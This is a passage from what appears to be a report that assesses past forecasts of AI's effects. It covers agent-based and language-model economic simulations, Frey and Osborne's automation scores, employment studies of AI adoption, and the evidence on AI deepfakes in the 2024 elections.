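The Austrian model did less well when other researchers applied it to Italy. Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti (2025), in *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model*, found that it forecast Italian GDP worse than the AR(1) rule and a VAR for up to a year ahead, and slightly better over two or three years. It did not predict the debt crisis of 2011 to 2013. Its forecasts soon returned to much the same average growth whatever the initial state of the economy, so they did not distinguish booms from recessions.

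Di Domenico and colleagues also varied the number of actors. Their simulations of Austria ranged from one simulated person per 100,000 real people to one per real person, and the forecasts were about equally accurate throughout. This undermines the common argument that adding actors makes a simulation more realistic and therefore more accurate. The researchers point out that the simulated actors hardly differ in ways that matter. All firms in an industry use the same production method, all households share one spending rule, and everyone expects the growth that an AR(1) rule predicts. A model whose actors all forecast with the AR(1) rule is likely to perform much like that rule. The researchers judge that the model works mainly as a conventional statistical model and that the detailed data add little.

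The most favourable evidence comes from Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024). In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, they extended the Austrian model with a housing market, more detailed lending, and households that differ in age, income and wealth. They adjusted seven settings to fit past data and tested the model on 38 countries, with 20 starting dates from 2013 to 2017. Their main version's typical GDP error was 43 percent lower than the AR(1) rule's after one year and 62 percent lower after three. The original Austrian model did worse than the AR(1) rule on GDP at every horizon, by 9 percent after one year.

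Results from 38 countries are much harder to attribute to luck than results from one. But Wiese and colleagues report median errors, which hide the worst failures. Their forecasts also start too late to cover the financial crisis, and most start after the debt crisis. They chose the seven settings to adjust because these seemed to improve forecasts most. If they judged this on the test years, the test was not fully out of sample. The percentages are also hard to compare with Poledna's. The AR(1) rule's error for GDP grows only from 0.7 to 1.1 percent between one quarter and three years in the 38-country test, but more than fivefold in the Austrian test. The two teams must therefore be measuring different things.

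One of the model's settings controls how much a firm's own prospects affect its production plans, and two others control how much its own costs and demand affect its prices. In all 38 countries the best fit set all three to zero, so firms planned and priced according to forecasts for their whole industry or the whole economy. The model forecast better when firms ignored their own circumstances, although agent-based modellers usually argue that conventional models miss such differences between actors. Leaving out these differences may not matter for forecasting GDP, but it probably does for forecasting clerks' jobs, which depend on which firms adopt AI first.

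Jaraiz (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*, tested how little data a forecasting model needs. His simulation starts with about 2,000 workers and one table of what 64 industries buy from one another. Workers start firms where they notice unmet demand, and firms that run out of money close. After 20 or more simulated years, the surviving firms roughly reproduce the table. The model then runs freely for 12 simulated months, and its growth in those months is the forecast for the following year.

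For Austria, Jaraiz reports that the simulation's growth forecasts had an average error of 0.42 percentage points in five "normal" years, about as good as professional forecasters. Guessing 2 percent growth every year would have given an average error of 0.54 points. Over all nine years from 2011 to 2019, however, the simulation's average error was 1.22 points, while the same guess would have missed by only about 0.8 points, based on the official growth rates Jaraiz lists.

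Jaraiz leaves out 2012 to 2015 on the grounds that the European debt crisis held growth below what the economy's structure could support. Professional forecasters also did badly in 2013, when all seven institutions he lists expected growth of around 1 percent and output fell by 0.3 percent. But a forecaster can't know in advance whether next year will be normal. The same model's forecasts for Germany were 3.7 points too high on average, and Jaraiz found some disturbance in all nine years. A theory that describes only undisturbed years would be of little use for forecasting such an economy. Jaraiz takes the German result as a sign that the model also needs to simulate Germany's trading partners.

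### Simulated people who can talk

All of these models rely on written rules, which are the part most likely to fail when AI changes how people work. Generative simulation replaces the rules with a large language model. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews the field and describes how these simulations are built. The modeller usually gives each actor a persona with details such as age, work and character. The modeller may write the personas by hand, generate them with AI or take them from survey data. The actor also has a memory that stores and retrieves events, and often a module for making plans and acting on them.

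To simulate a payroll clerk, the program might send the language model a description of a 52-year-old woman with a mortgage, her memory of two colleagues who were not replaced, and the news that her employer has bought an AI agent. The language model replies that she will ask about a bookkeeping course. The program adds this decision to her memory and perhaps to her colleagues'. Unlike a worker in the occupational mobility model, the simulated clerk can respond to a situation that nobody wrote a rule for.

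The simulation that Lee describes models New Yorkers during the Covid-19 pandemic. Consulting a language model separately for millions of people would be very expensive, so Ayush Chopra and colleagues sorted 8.4 million people into types and asked the model how each type would behave (*On the Limits of Agency in Agent-Based Models*, 2024). They compared versions of the simulation by how well each predicted waves of disease and unemployment rates. Using types makes it affordable to simulate a whole city, but people of the same type then differ only by chance, so a simulation with millions of actors can have very little variety, as the Austrian model shows.

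Larooij and Törnberg found that many researchers checked such simulations only by judging whether the actors seemed believable, which is a poor test of a forecast. If 60 percent of clerks retrain in a simulation but only 5 percent do in reality, a simulated clerk might still explain convincingly why she is retraining, and her explanation would not reveal the error. To validate a simulation, a modeller has to show that its results are accurate enough for the intended use, and Larooij and Törnberg judged that even the most rigorous studies had not adequately done so.

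Some researchers argue that language models may make the old problems of agent-based modelling worse. In Schelling's model of segregation, anyone can see the rule that makes a household move and test what happens when it changes. A language model's answer depends on billions of parameters and can vary even when the question stays the same. Researchers already struggled to reproduce older agent-based models, and some published findings turned out to come from software bugs. Researchers who use a commercial language model also depend on a company that may replace it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

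Language models also tend to exaggerate stereotypes when they play members of a social group, which can distort totals as well as individual behaviour. Suppose real clerks would leave their occupation after pay cuts anywhere from 5 to 40 percent, while simulated clerks all leave at around 20 percent. A 15 percent cut would then make many real clerks leave but almost no simulated ones, and a 25 percent cut would make all the simulated clerks leave at once. The modeller would report a sudden tipping point that exists only in the simulation. Simulated people may also act on memories of events that never happened to them.

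### When the model has read the answer

Larooij and Törnberg warn that the language model in a generative simulation may reproduce historical events from its training text, while the modeller believes they are emerging from the simulation. Machine-learning researchers call this leakage, because information about the answer has got into the forecast. Simulations that run on written rules do not have this problem.

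Suppose a researcher in 2026 repeats the British lockdown forecast with actors played by a current language model, telling them that it is April 2020 and giving them no later information. The model was still trained on thousands of articles about empty restaurants, closed car factories and the record fall in output. If the simulation produces a fall of 22 percent, the researcher can't tell whether it predicted how people would behave or reproduced what they did from the training data. The forecast by Pichler and colleagues couldn't have benefited in this way, because they made it in May 2020, before anyone had written about the outcome. The same doubt applies to the New York simulation, because its subject was a heavily reported pandemic that was over before the researchers ran it.

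Removing names and dates helps only a little, because a language model may still recognise a pandemic from details such as furloughs and closed schools. Testing on events that happened after the language model's training ended is safer. The cleanest method, though slow, is to publish the forecast first and wait for the outcome, as Pichler's team did.

Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues are more optimistic in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025). They argue that researchers can overcome the main obstacles, for example by giving the language model richer context or training it further on social science data. They think such simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, and they expect wider uses as language models improve.

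A researcher who uses a language model to simulate clerks while improving a questionnaire will then give the questionnaire to real clerks, whose answers will expose most of the simulation's mistakes. A ministry that uses simulated clerks to forecast unemployment can't check the forecast this way until it has the actual unemployment figures. Larooij and Törnberg finished searching for studies in March 2025, and today's language models are far more capable, so they may simulate people better than the models in those studies. But newer models are also trained on text about more recent events, which leaves fewer past outcomes on which to test them fairly.

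### Simulations of AI's own effects

None of the main simulations of AI's effects on work discussed so far has faced a test like those in Britain and Austria. The occupational mobility model has passed only a test of fit, and its projections for automation cover 30 years. Fofanah's model describes a small artificial labour market. The scenarios by Korinek and colleagues run to 2030 but have no probabilities attached, so nobody will be able to score them as forecasts even then.

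The record on GDP is only indirect evidence for such models. It comes mostly from the 2010s, when AI agents did no office work, and it shows that a simulation can match a simple statistical rule while the economy goes on much as before. Advocates of simulation promise that their models will do better when the economy is disrupted, since a rule fitted to past growth can't foresee a new disturbance. The lockdown forecast supports them, because an AR(1) rule with data up to 2019 would have predicted continued growth. The Italian debt crisis counts against them, though the two tests differed: the modellers knew about the lockdown and put it into the model, but for Italy they relied on the statistics alone.

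AI, like the lockdown, affects some industries far more than others. To model it in the same way, modellers would need an equivalent of the lockdown's list of closed workplaces. They could adapt the survey of critical inputs by asking people who run offices which tasks an AI agent could take over for two months without stopping the work. The answers would be opinions, as the analysts' were, but about agents already on sale and a period short enough to check.

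A generative simulation of AI's effects would have leakage from published predictions rather than from known outcomes. The language model that plays an employer has been trained on many predictions about what AI will do to clerical work in 2028, so if the simulated employers stop hiring clerks, they may only be repeating what commentators expected. Several such simulations might then agree with one another and with published opinion because their models were trained on the same articles.

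A fair test would have to separate errors in the model from errors in its inputs. Suppose a ministry publishes a forecast in January 2027 that 4 percent of clerks will be unemployed two years later, along with its assumption about how many clerks employers will want. In 2029 the true figure is 6 percent. The ministry reruns the unaltered model with the number of clerks employers actually wanted, and gets 5.7 percent. Most of the error then came from the assumption about employers, and the model's rules for how clerks look for work were roughly right. If the rerun still gave 4 percent, the rules would be wrong, and better data on AI adoption would not have improved the forecast.

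Modellers could test some claims sooner. The occupational mobility model implies that when two occupations lose the same share of demand, the one whose workers have fewer routes into growing occupations will have more long-term unemployment. A statistical office could list pairs of such occupations now, record which of each pair the model predicts will do worse, and check the predictions against its surveys every year. Guessing would get about half the pairs right, so the model would have to do clearly better than that, and better than a ranking by the occupations' past unemployment.

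## What was predicted for jobs and what happened

The occupational mobility model took its automation scores from a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, famous for estimating that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. The scores are old enough to compare with what happened to employment, and researchers have done so. Others have begun to check newer predictions about language models in the same way.

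### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, started with 70 occupations whose prospects they felt sure of. With a group of machine-learning researchers at Oxford, they read the official description of each occupation and asked whether computers could do all its tasks, given enough data. They gave an occupation a 1 if the answer was yes and a 0 otherwise. Cashiers, dishwashers and insurance underwriters were among the 37 that got a 1, while surgeons, waiters and chief executives got a 0.

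Frey and Osborne then used a computer program to extend these judgements to all 702 occupations for which they had data. They described each occupation by nine traits from O\*NET, a database run for the US Department of Labor. Three traits concern handling objects (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces), two concern creativity (originality and fine arts), and four concern social skill (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others). They chose these traits because engineers found such abilities the hardest to build into machines.

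The program gave each occupation a score *f*, which was high if its traits resembled those of occupations labelled 1, and converted the score into a probability:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*f*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, 0.85 gives 70 percent and 3 gives 95 percent. Frey and Osborne trained the program on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the rest. Given one occupation the experts had labelled 1 and another they had labelled 0, it ranked the first higher about 89 percent of the time. This shows that the program could reproduce the experts' opinions, but not that those opinions were right.

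Finally, they called every occupation with a probability above 0.7 "high risk" and added up the jobs in those occupations as of 2010. The 47 percent therefore includes every job in an occupation at 0.71 and none in an occupation at 0.69. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, recalculated the share with slightly different employment figures. They got 48 percent with the same cut-off, 64 percent with a cut-off of 0.5, and 31 percent with a cut-off of 0.9.

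Frey and Osborne claimed only that computers could potentially do these jobs "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, and wrote that "we make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". By this report's definitions, the 47 percent is an exposure measure for whole occupations. But they also called the probabilities a rough timeline and expected computers to replace the highest-scoring occupations relatively soon, so readers had some reason to read the number as a forecast.

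### What happened to the occupations they scored

Coelli and Borland doubt that the experts knew the jobs well enough to label them. For example, the experts labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the official task list for those jobs includes interviewing workers and advising managers. The experts also had to assume that the necessary data existed, even though collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs.

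Coelli and Borland then tested whether employment grew more slowly between 2013 and 2018 in occupations with higher scores. They did not require the scores to predict the number of jobs, which depends on much besides technology. Occupations with higher scores did grow somewhat more slowly. An occupation with a probability of 1 grew by about 6 percent over the five years, compared with 13 percent for one with a probability of 0. But the scores accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth between occupations. The high-risk group as a whole grew by about 7 percent, and the number of personal care aides, whom Frey and Osborne had put at high risk, nearly doubled to more than two million.

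Economists already had a simpler way to predict which jobs computers would affect: they asked whether the work was routine and whether it was mental or manual. Once Coelli and Borland accounted for these categories, Frey and Osborne's scores added nothing that they could distinguish from chance. Routine mental work, mostly in offices and sales, grew by about 1 percent, while the other three categories grew by 11 to 12 percent. Frey and Osborne were right that office support would do badly, but economists could have predicted this with the older method. Frey and Osborne also expected most transport and logistics workers to be among the first replaced by computers, but routine manual work, which includes driving, grew as fast as non-routine work.

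Later tests found that employment tended to be weaker in occupations rated at higher risk. The think tank ITIF (2022) found a correlation of −0.26 between the risk scores and employment growth from 2013 to 2021, so the scores account for about 7 percent of the variation in growth. Employment rose 16.4 percent among insurance underwriters, at the top of the risk ranking, and fell 8.9 percent among recreational therapists, at the bottom. An OECD study of 21 countries, *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, found that employment over about a decade grew by 6 percent in high-risk jobs and 18 percent in low-risk jobs, and that total employment grew in every country. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, found weaker employment between 2019 and 2024 in occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated high or moderate risk than in those rated low risk, though the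 pandemic affected some occupations much more than others in those years.

A planner could usually have used the scores to predict which of two large groups of occupations would grow more slowly. The scores were nearly useless for a single occupation, and they included no dates. Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation* finds that most other methods also rank occupations by how easily machines could do them without estimating when that would happen.

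### From exposure to employment

Newer exposure measures score single tasks instead of whole occupations. In the best-known one, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated whether a language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half without reducing quality. In a common version, a task counts as 1 if a chatbot alone could do this, 0.5 if the model would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. If a clerk has ten equally important tasks, of which four count as 1, four as 0.5 and two as 0, the job's exposure is (4 + 2)/10, or 0.6.

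An exposure score leaves out adoption and demand, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60 percent of clerks will lose their jobs. Suppose a company has 100 such clerks and uses AI for only a quarter of the exposed work, or 15 percent of the total. If AI halves the time for that part, the clerks need 7.5 percent fewer hours to do the same work. If the service then gets cheaper or faster and customers order 8 percent more of it, the company needs 99.9 clerks (92.5 × 1.08). With full use of AI and no extra orders, it would need 70, although the exposure score is the same.

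Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, make this criticism of exposure measures in general, and add that the speed of adoption depends on costs, law and social acceptance. These measures generally rank well-paid jobs as the most exposed to AI, whereas Frey and Osborne found low-paid jobs most at risk. Retraining planned from Frey and Osborne's 2013 scores would therefore have missed many of the workers most exposed to chatbots.

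Anthropic's Economic Index comes closer to measuring adoption. It counts what people ask Claude to do and separates requests to complete a task from requests for help with one. But it covers only one company's customers, and a request to write a letter doesn't show whether the customer would otherwise have paid a clerk to write it.

In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than they do within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, and that radiologists are in short supply. AI does read scans, but that is only part of a radiologist's job, which also includes comparing scans with patients' histories, deciding which cases are urgent and signing the reports.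 An ageing population also needs more scans, so training fewer radiologists would have made hospital backlogs even longer.

### Amodei's warning and McCrory's assessment

Dario Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. It is too early to call him wrong, because the five years end in May 2030. American unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026. To reach 10 percent by May 2030, it would have to rise by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which is slower than it rose in the recession that began in 2007.

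Even in 2030, it may be hard to judge whether the warning was right. Amodei said that the job losses and unemployment "could" happen, which is consistent with a probability of 5 percent or 90 percent. There is no official count of entry-level white-collar jobs. One part of the warning could also come true without the other. If companies stopped hiring graduates for office work and the graduates became nurses or electricians, half the jobs might disappear without much unemployment.

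*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Amodei's position has since moved back and forth. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people will do the remaining 10 percent and become ten times as productive. Employment would then stay level only if customers bought ten times as much. In June he said that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology. Because his position has shifted, an assessment of his original forecast should use the terms he stated in May 2025.

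Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Unemployment had risen no faster among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among other workers. He attributed this partly to AI's uneven abilities, since there was no occupation in which Claude handled every task. He forecast that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment over the following year.

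Lichtenberg treats this as a rebuttal of Amodei. It does count against any claim that AI was already replacing office workers on a large scale in mid-2026. But McCrory's forecast runs only to July 2027, so both men could be right if unemployment rises after that. Having a date makes McCrory's forecast easier to check, but if unemployment does rise, economists will still have to work out how much of the rise AI caused.

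Unemployment figures by occupation can also leave out the people Amodei was talking about. Statisticians normally assign an unemployed person to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who has never had a job isn't assigned to any occupation, so McCrory's comparison could show no difference even if banks and law firms had stopped hiring graduates. Those graduates would count towards total unemployment if they were looking for work, but not if they had stayed at university.

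### Chatbot users in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) measured chatbot adoption directly by surveying 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces with Statistics Denmark in late 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations where they expected chatbots to have the earliest and strongest effects, including office clerks, accountants and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of each worker's pay and hours.

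They used difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups changed over the same period. If chatbot users' monthly pay rose from 40,000 to 42,000 kroner while similar non-users' pay rose from 39,000 to 41,000, both rises would be 2,000 and the estimated effect would be zero. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without chatbots.

Two years after the release of ChatGPT, the estimated effects on pay and hours were close to zero, and the study could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. It found no effect even among daily users. Yet at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, provided in-house ones and trained staff to use them, 93 percent of workers had used one for work and 19 percent said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks.

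Chatbot users changed occupation more often, and those who switched saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but too few switched to affect the average. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and dismissed people, including early-career workers, at about the same rate as others. This is strong evidence about the effects of chatbots in Danish offices up to December 2024, but weak evidence about AI agents, which hardly anyone was using then.

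### Young workers in the United States

The evidence that most closely matches Amodei's warning comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month at firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to language models, using Eloundou's ratings.

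They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89/110 is 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

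The 19 percent gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people into exposed occupations, and it also counts the growth in less exposed work, so it isn't the share of young people who lost their jobs. If two occupations each employ 100 young people, and ten who would have entered the exposed one take jobs in the other instead, employment is 90 in one and 110 in the other. That is a gap of 18 percent, although nobody is out of work. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at the ADP firms was about 2 percent lower than in November 2022. It had grown in every older age group, though, so moves between occupations are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

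Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they adjust for how much education each occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The declines also occurred mainly in occupations where people use Claude to complete tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it more for help. Neither higher interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that pattern. AI is therefore a plausible cause of part of the gap, but nobody has established how large a part. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues promise to update the main results every month, which will show whether the gap continues to grow.

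### Companies exposed to AI agents

Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, looked specifically for the effects of agents. They calculated the weekly growth in agent use from the records of OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2 percent of the world's AI use. They then checked how each American company's share price moved with that growth, after allowing for the market as a whole. A company whose shares tended to rise when agent use grew faster has high exposure by this measure.

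The researchers compared these exposures with 34.8 million job advertisements from 1,784 listed companies. In September 2025, Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, which greatly expanded what agents could do. Before the release, exposure was not significantly related to growth in advertisements. Over the next six months, that growth was 4.73 percent lower for each standard deviation of exposure (a typical distance from the average company). A company with exposure one standard deviation above average would have posted about 953 advertisements for every 1,000 posted by a similar company of average exposure. The decline was in junior and mid-level jobs. Advertisements for senior jobs did not change significantly, and advertised wages did not fall.

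This is some of the first evidence about agents across many industries, but the 4.73 percent estimate is for job advertisements, not employment, and a company may advertise less because fewer of its staff are leaving. The estimate also compares companies with one another, so it can't give the effect on the whole economy. It would be the same if every company had posted an extra 100 advertisements. Finally, share prices reflect what investors believe, and investors may have noticed something else about these companies that also reduced hiring, although the absence of any relation before the release makes this less likely.

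The older exposure measures, including Eloundou's, barely predicted which companies would cut their advertising. That is a poor result for measures that governments still use to decide which workers are at risk, although they rate occupations and were tested here on companies.

### Why the results can differ

| Study | What it compares | Data end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish chatbot users and similar non-users | December 2024 | No average effect on pay or hours above 2% |
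| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young Americans in more and less exposed occupations | June 2026 | Employment 19% below the level needed to keep pace |
| Borri and colleagues | US companies with more and less exposure to agents | 2026 | 4.73% lower growth in job advertisements over six months |

These results look inconsistent only if we read each as the effect of AI on jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in exposed occupations in Denmark, but it was no greater at firms that had adopted chatbots. The simplest explanation is that something other than AI caused the Danish decline. But AI may have reduced hiring at both groups of firms. Firms without chatbots might lose orders to firms that have them, or stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon. If AI led both groups to cut junior hiring from 100 to 90, a difference-in-differences estimate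 of its effect would be zero. The Danish study is therefore good evidence about users, but it cannot rule out spillovers.

AI agents may affect hiring in 2026 even if chatbots did not in 2024. Agents accounted for about 8.5 percent of the AI use that OpenRouter recorded in September 2025 and 76.8 percent a year later. Interest rates and the aftermath of the pandemic explain the early part of the American gap more convincingly than its growth since 2025.

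A large change for a small group can also be hard to see in a national total. If young people in exposed occupations make up 3 percent of all workers, an 11 percent fall in their number removes about one job in 300 over three and a half years. Total employment at the ADP firms grew by 6 percent in that time. McCrory could therefore find no effect in the unemployment rate even while a graduate looking for a first office job had much worse prospects than a few years earlier.

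### Which part of the predictions went wrong

| Step | What people predicted | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | Creative and social tasks would stay hard for machines for a decade or two (Frey and Osborne, 2013) | Within about ten years, language models could write, program and answer customers |
| From task to job | Hospitals would need no new radiologists (Hinton, 2016) | AI reads scans, and radiologists are in short supply |
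| From exposure to employment | 47 percent of jobs would disappear (a common misreading of Frey and Osborne) | High-risk occupations grew by about 7 percent in five years |
| Entry-level office work | Half the jobs could go by 2030 (Amodei, 2025) | Fewer young people hired in exposed occupations, no general rise in unemployment |

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. Members of the public and people with strong records in forecasting contests made the largest errors. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were the only group that was too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd had expected AI models to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by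 September.

Forecasts of job loss, by contrast, have tended to be too high, at least those that gave a date that has passed. Hinton was roughly right about what the software could do but wrong about its effect on radiologists' jobs. This record does not by itself justify discounting Amodei's warning, because underestimating what AI can do and overestimating how much people will use it can offset each other for a while. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to be able to do 20 percent of office work and people to use it for half of that, or 10 percent of the total. In fact AI can do 50 percent, but people use it for only a tenth of that, so it does 5 percent and the forecast looks twice as high as it should have been. If people later use AI for 40 percent of what it can do, it will do 20 percent of all office work, which is twice the forecast.

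Adoption may already be catching up. Todd reports that the contest forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and that by July they were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year. Revenue is a closer measure of adoption than a mathematics score because it reflects what customers pay for.

Employment statistics could also make AI look more harmful than it is. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, point out that payrolls show a lost job at once, while new work often begins with unpaid founders and companies that do not exist yet. By 1998, American firms founded in 1978 or later, as computers spread, employed 42 percent of workers on payrolls. Employment at older firms shrank, so a forecaster who had watched only those firms would have been much too pessimistic. Both researchers work at micro1, an AI company with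 an interest in that argument, but the historical figures come from census data.

In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden improvement in AI cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent at once, while the same improvement spread over seven years cuts them by at most a quarter of a percent. They also found no relation between exposure to language models and the number of jobs that American workplaces created or cut up to March 2026. Their model predicts this result, but they acknowledge that any model in which AI has no effect on jobs would predict it too.

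It is too early to say whether forecasts of job loss from language models were too high, or whether low forecasts of AI's economic effects were too low. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years, and most of those years are still to come.

### Language models as forecasters

AI might make these forecasts better than people do. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (Osborn, Valecha and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the number of job advertisements on the website Indeed in 55 sectors, such as software, nursing and retail. The models were given the figures for each quarter from 2020 to 2023 and had to forecast the eight quarters of 2024 and 2025. In some tests the researchers asked for the numbers directly, and in others they asked for growth rates or told the model to think of relevant events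 first. They also had the models answer as a personnel manager, an economist or a policy researcher.

Structured instructions made the forecasts more stable, and asking the model to play a role sometimes helped with short-term trends. But accuracy varied greatly by sector and forecast horizon. A labour ministry would want to know beforehand which sectors a model forecasts well, and whether it beats a simple rule such as assuming next year will be like this one.

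The researchers withheld all figures after 2023 to prevent leakage, which works only if the model's training had also ended by then. Leakage is a greater risk in a second test, where the models saw figures on AI-related jobs for 2016 to 2019 and had to forecast 2020 to 2024. Those figures come from a World Economic Forum report that relies heavily on surveys of employers, so a model that matched them may have learned what employers expected rather than how many people they hired.

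## What was predicted for information and institutions and what happened

Predictions about elections are easier to check than predictions about jobs, because elections have set dates. In 2024, countries with more than 41 percent of the world's population were due to hold elections. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* reported that commentators had warned since the launch of ChatGPT that AI could create a "disinformation nightmare" that year. Nancy Gibbs, who directs Harvard's Shorenstein Center, said that history would remember 2024 as the first AI election (Harvard Magazine's *AI and Democracy* (2023)). Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians (realistic fake recordings or images made with AI) to "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote (Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*).

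Hardly any of these warnings could be scored as forecasts. The computer scientist Hany Farid wrote in August 2024 that AI misinformation would "definitely impact" the American election, but that nobody knew by how much (Farid and McIsaac's *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (2024)). That claim could not be refuted, because a single changed vote would make it true and nobody could show that no votes had changed. Protect Democracy's *How generative AI could make existing election threats even worse* came closer to a testable claim, predicting that AI would make old threats worse but probably not create new kinds. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted no misinformation apocalypse.

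### The evidence after the 2024 elections

Kapoor and Narayanan later checked their prediction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of political AI content from elections around the world in 2024. Half of the cases were not meant to deceive anyone. For the 39 that were, they estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. The estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars, as Reason reports. One video in the database used a hired actor and no AI. They concluded that the supply of fakes matters less than people's demand for stories that suit them.

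The cost estimate is convincing for a single fake but less so for thousands. In January 2024, up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received a call that used an AI copy of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. The man who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. If a voice actor would have charged $300, a campaign that wanted one recording would save only $299, but a campaign that wanted a different recording for each of 1,000 towns would save $299,000.

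Nobody seems to have done that in 2024. PolitiFact quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that AI did not drive two of the main false stories before the American vote, one about immigrants eating pets and the other about the government's response to hurricanes. The Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results. Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence in *Don't Panic (Yet)* and concluded that the large effects people had predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more.

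### What a quiet year can show

This is good evidence against the strongest warnings but much weaker evidence against small effects. If fakes had changed the minds of a tenth of voters, pollsters would have seen large movements that nothing else explained. But suppose fakes lead 3 voters in every 1,000 to switch from one candidate to the other. The gap between the candidates then changes by 6 votes per 1,000, or 0.6 percentage points. That could decide a close election, but a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points and would not detect it.

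WIRED's database also contains only the fakes that somebody noticed, so the most successful ones may be missing. A count of fakes leaves out cases in which people dismiss something real as fake. In 2024, a claim spread online that photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris were AI fakes, although thousands of people had been there (Atlantic Council, 2024). The preceding months of public warnings about AI fakes may have made the claim easier to believe.

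The warnings may also have helped prevent the harms they predicted. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, note that governments, campaigns and technology companies all changed how they worked in 2024, and caution against taking that year's success as a sign of stability.

Researchers also disagree about why deceptive fakes were rare. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes explanations based on the quality, cost and distribution of fakes, including Kapoor and Narayanan's. It finds that influencers and political consultants often use AI openly, or to promote their own side, because deception could bring lawsuits and damage their reputations. If fakes are rare because demand is low, better AI will change little, but if their makers fear the consequences, fakes could multiply wherever those makers can stay anonymous.

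By 2026, much of the concern had moved from fakes to chatbots. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that millions of people were using chatbots both to find and to produce information about elections. People on X asked the chatbot Grok to settle political arguments, including during Portugal's 2025 elections. Political campaigns reportedly began to use AI to hold text conversations with voters (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). An election office preparing for 2026 would have learned little about these uses by counting the deepfakes of 2024.

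### Persuasion in an experiment

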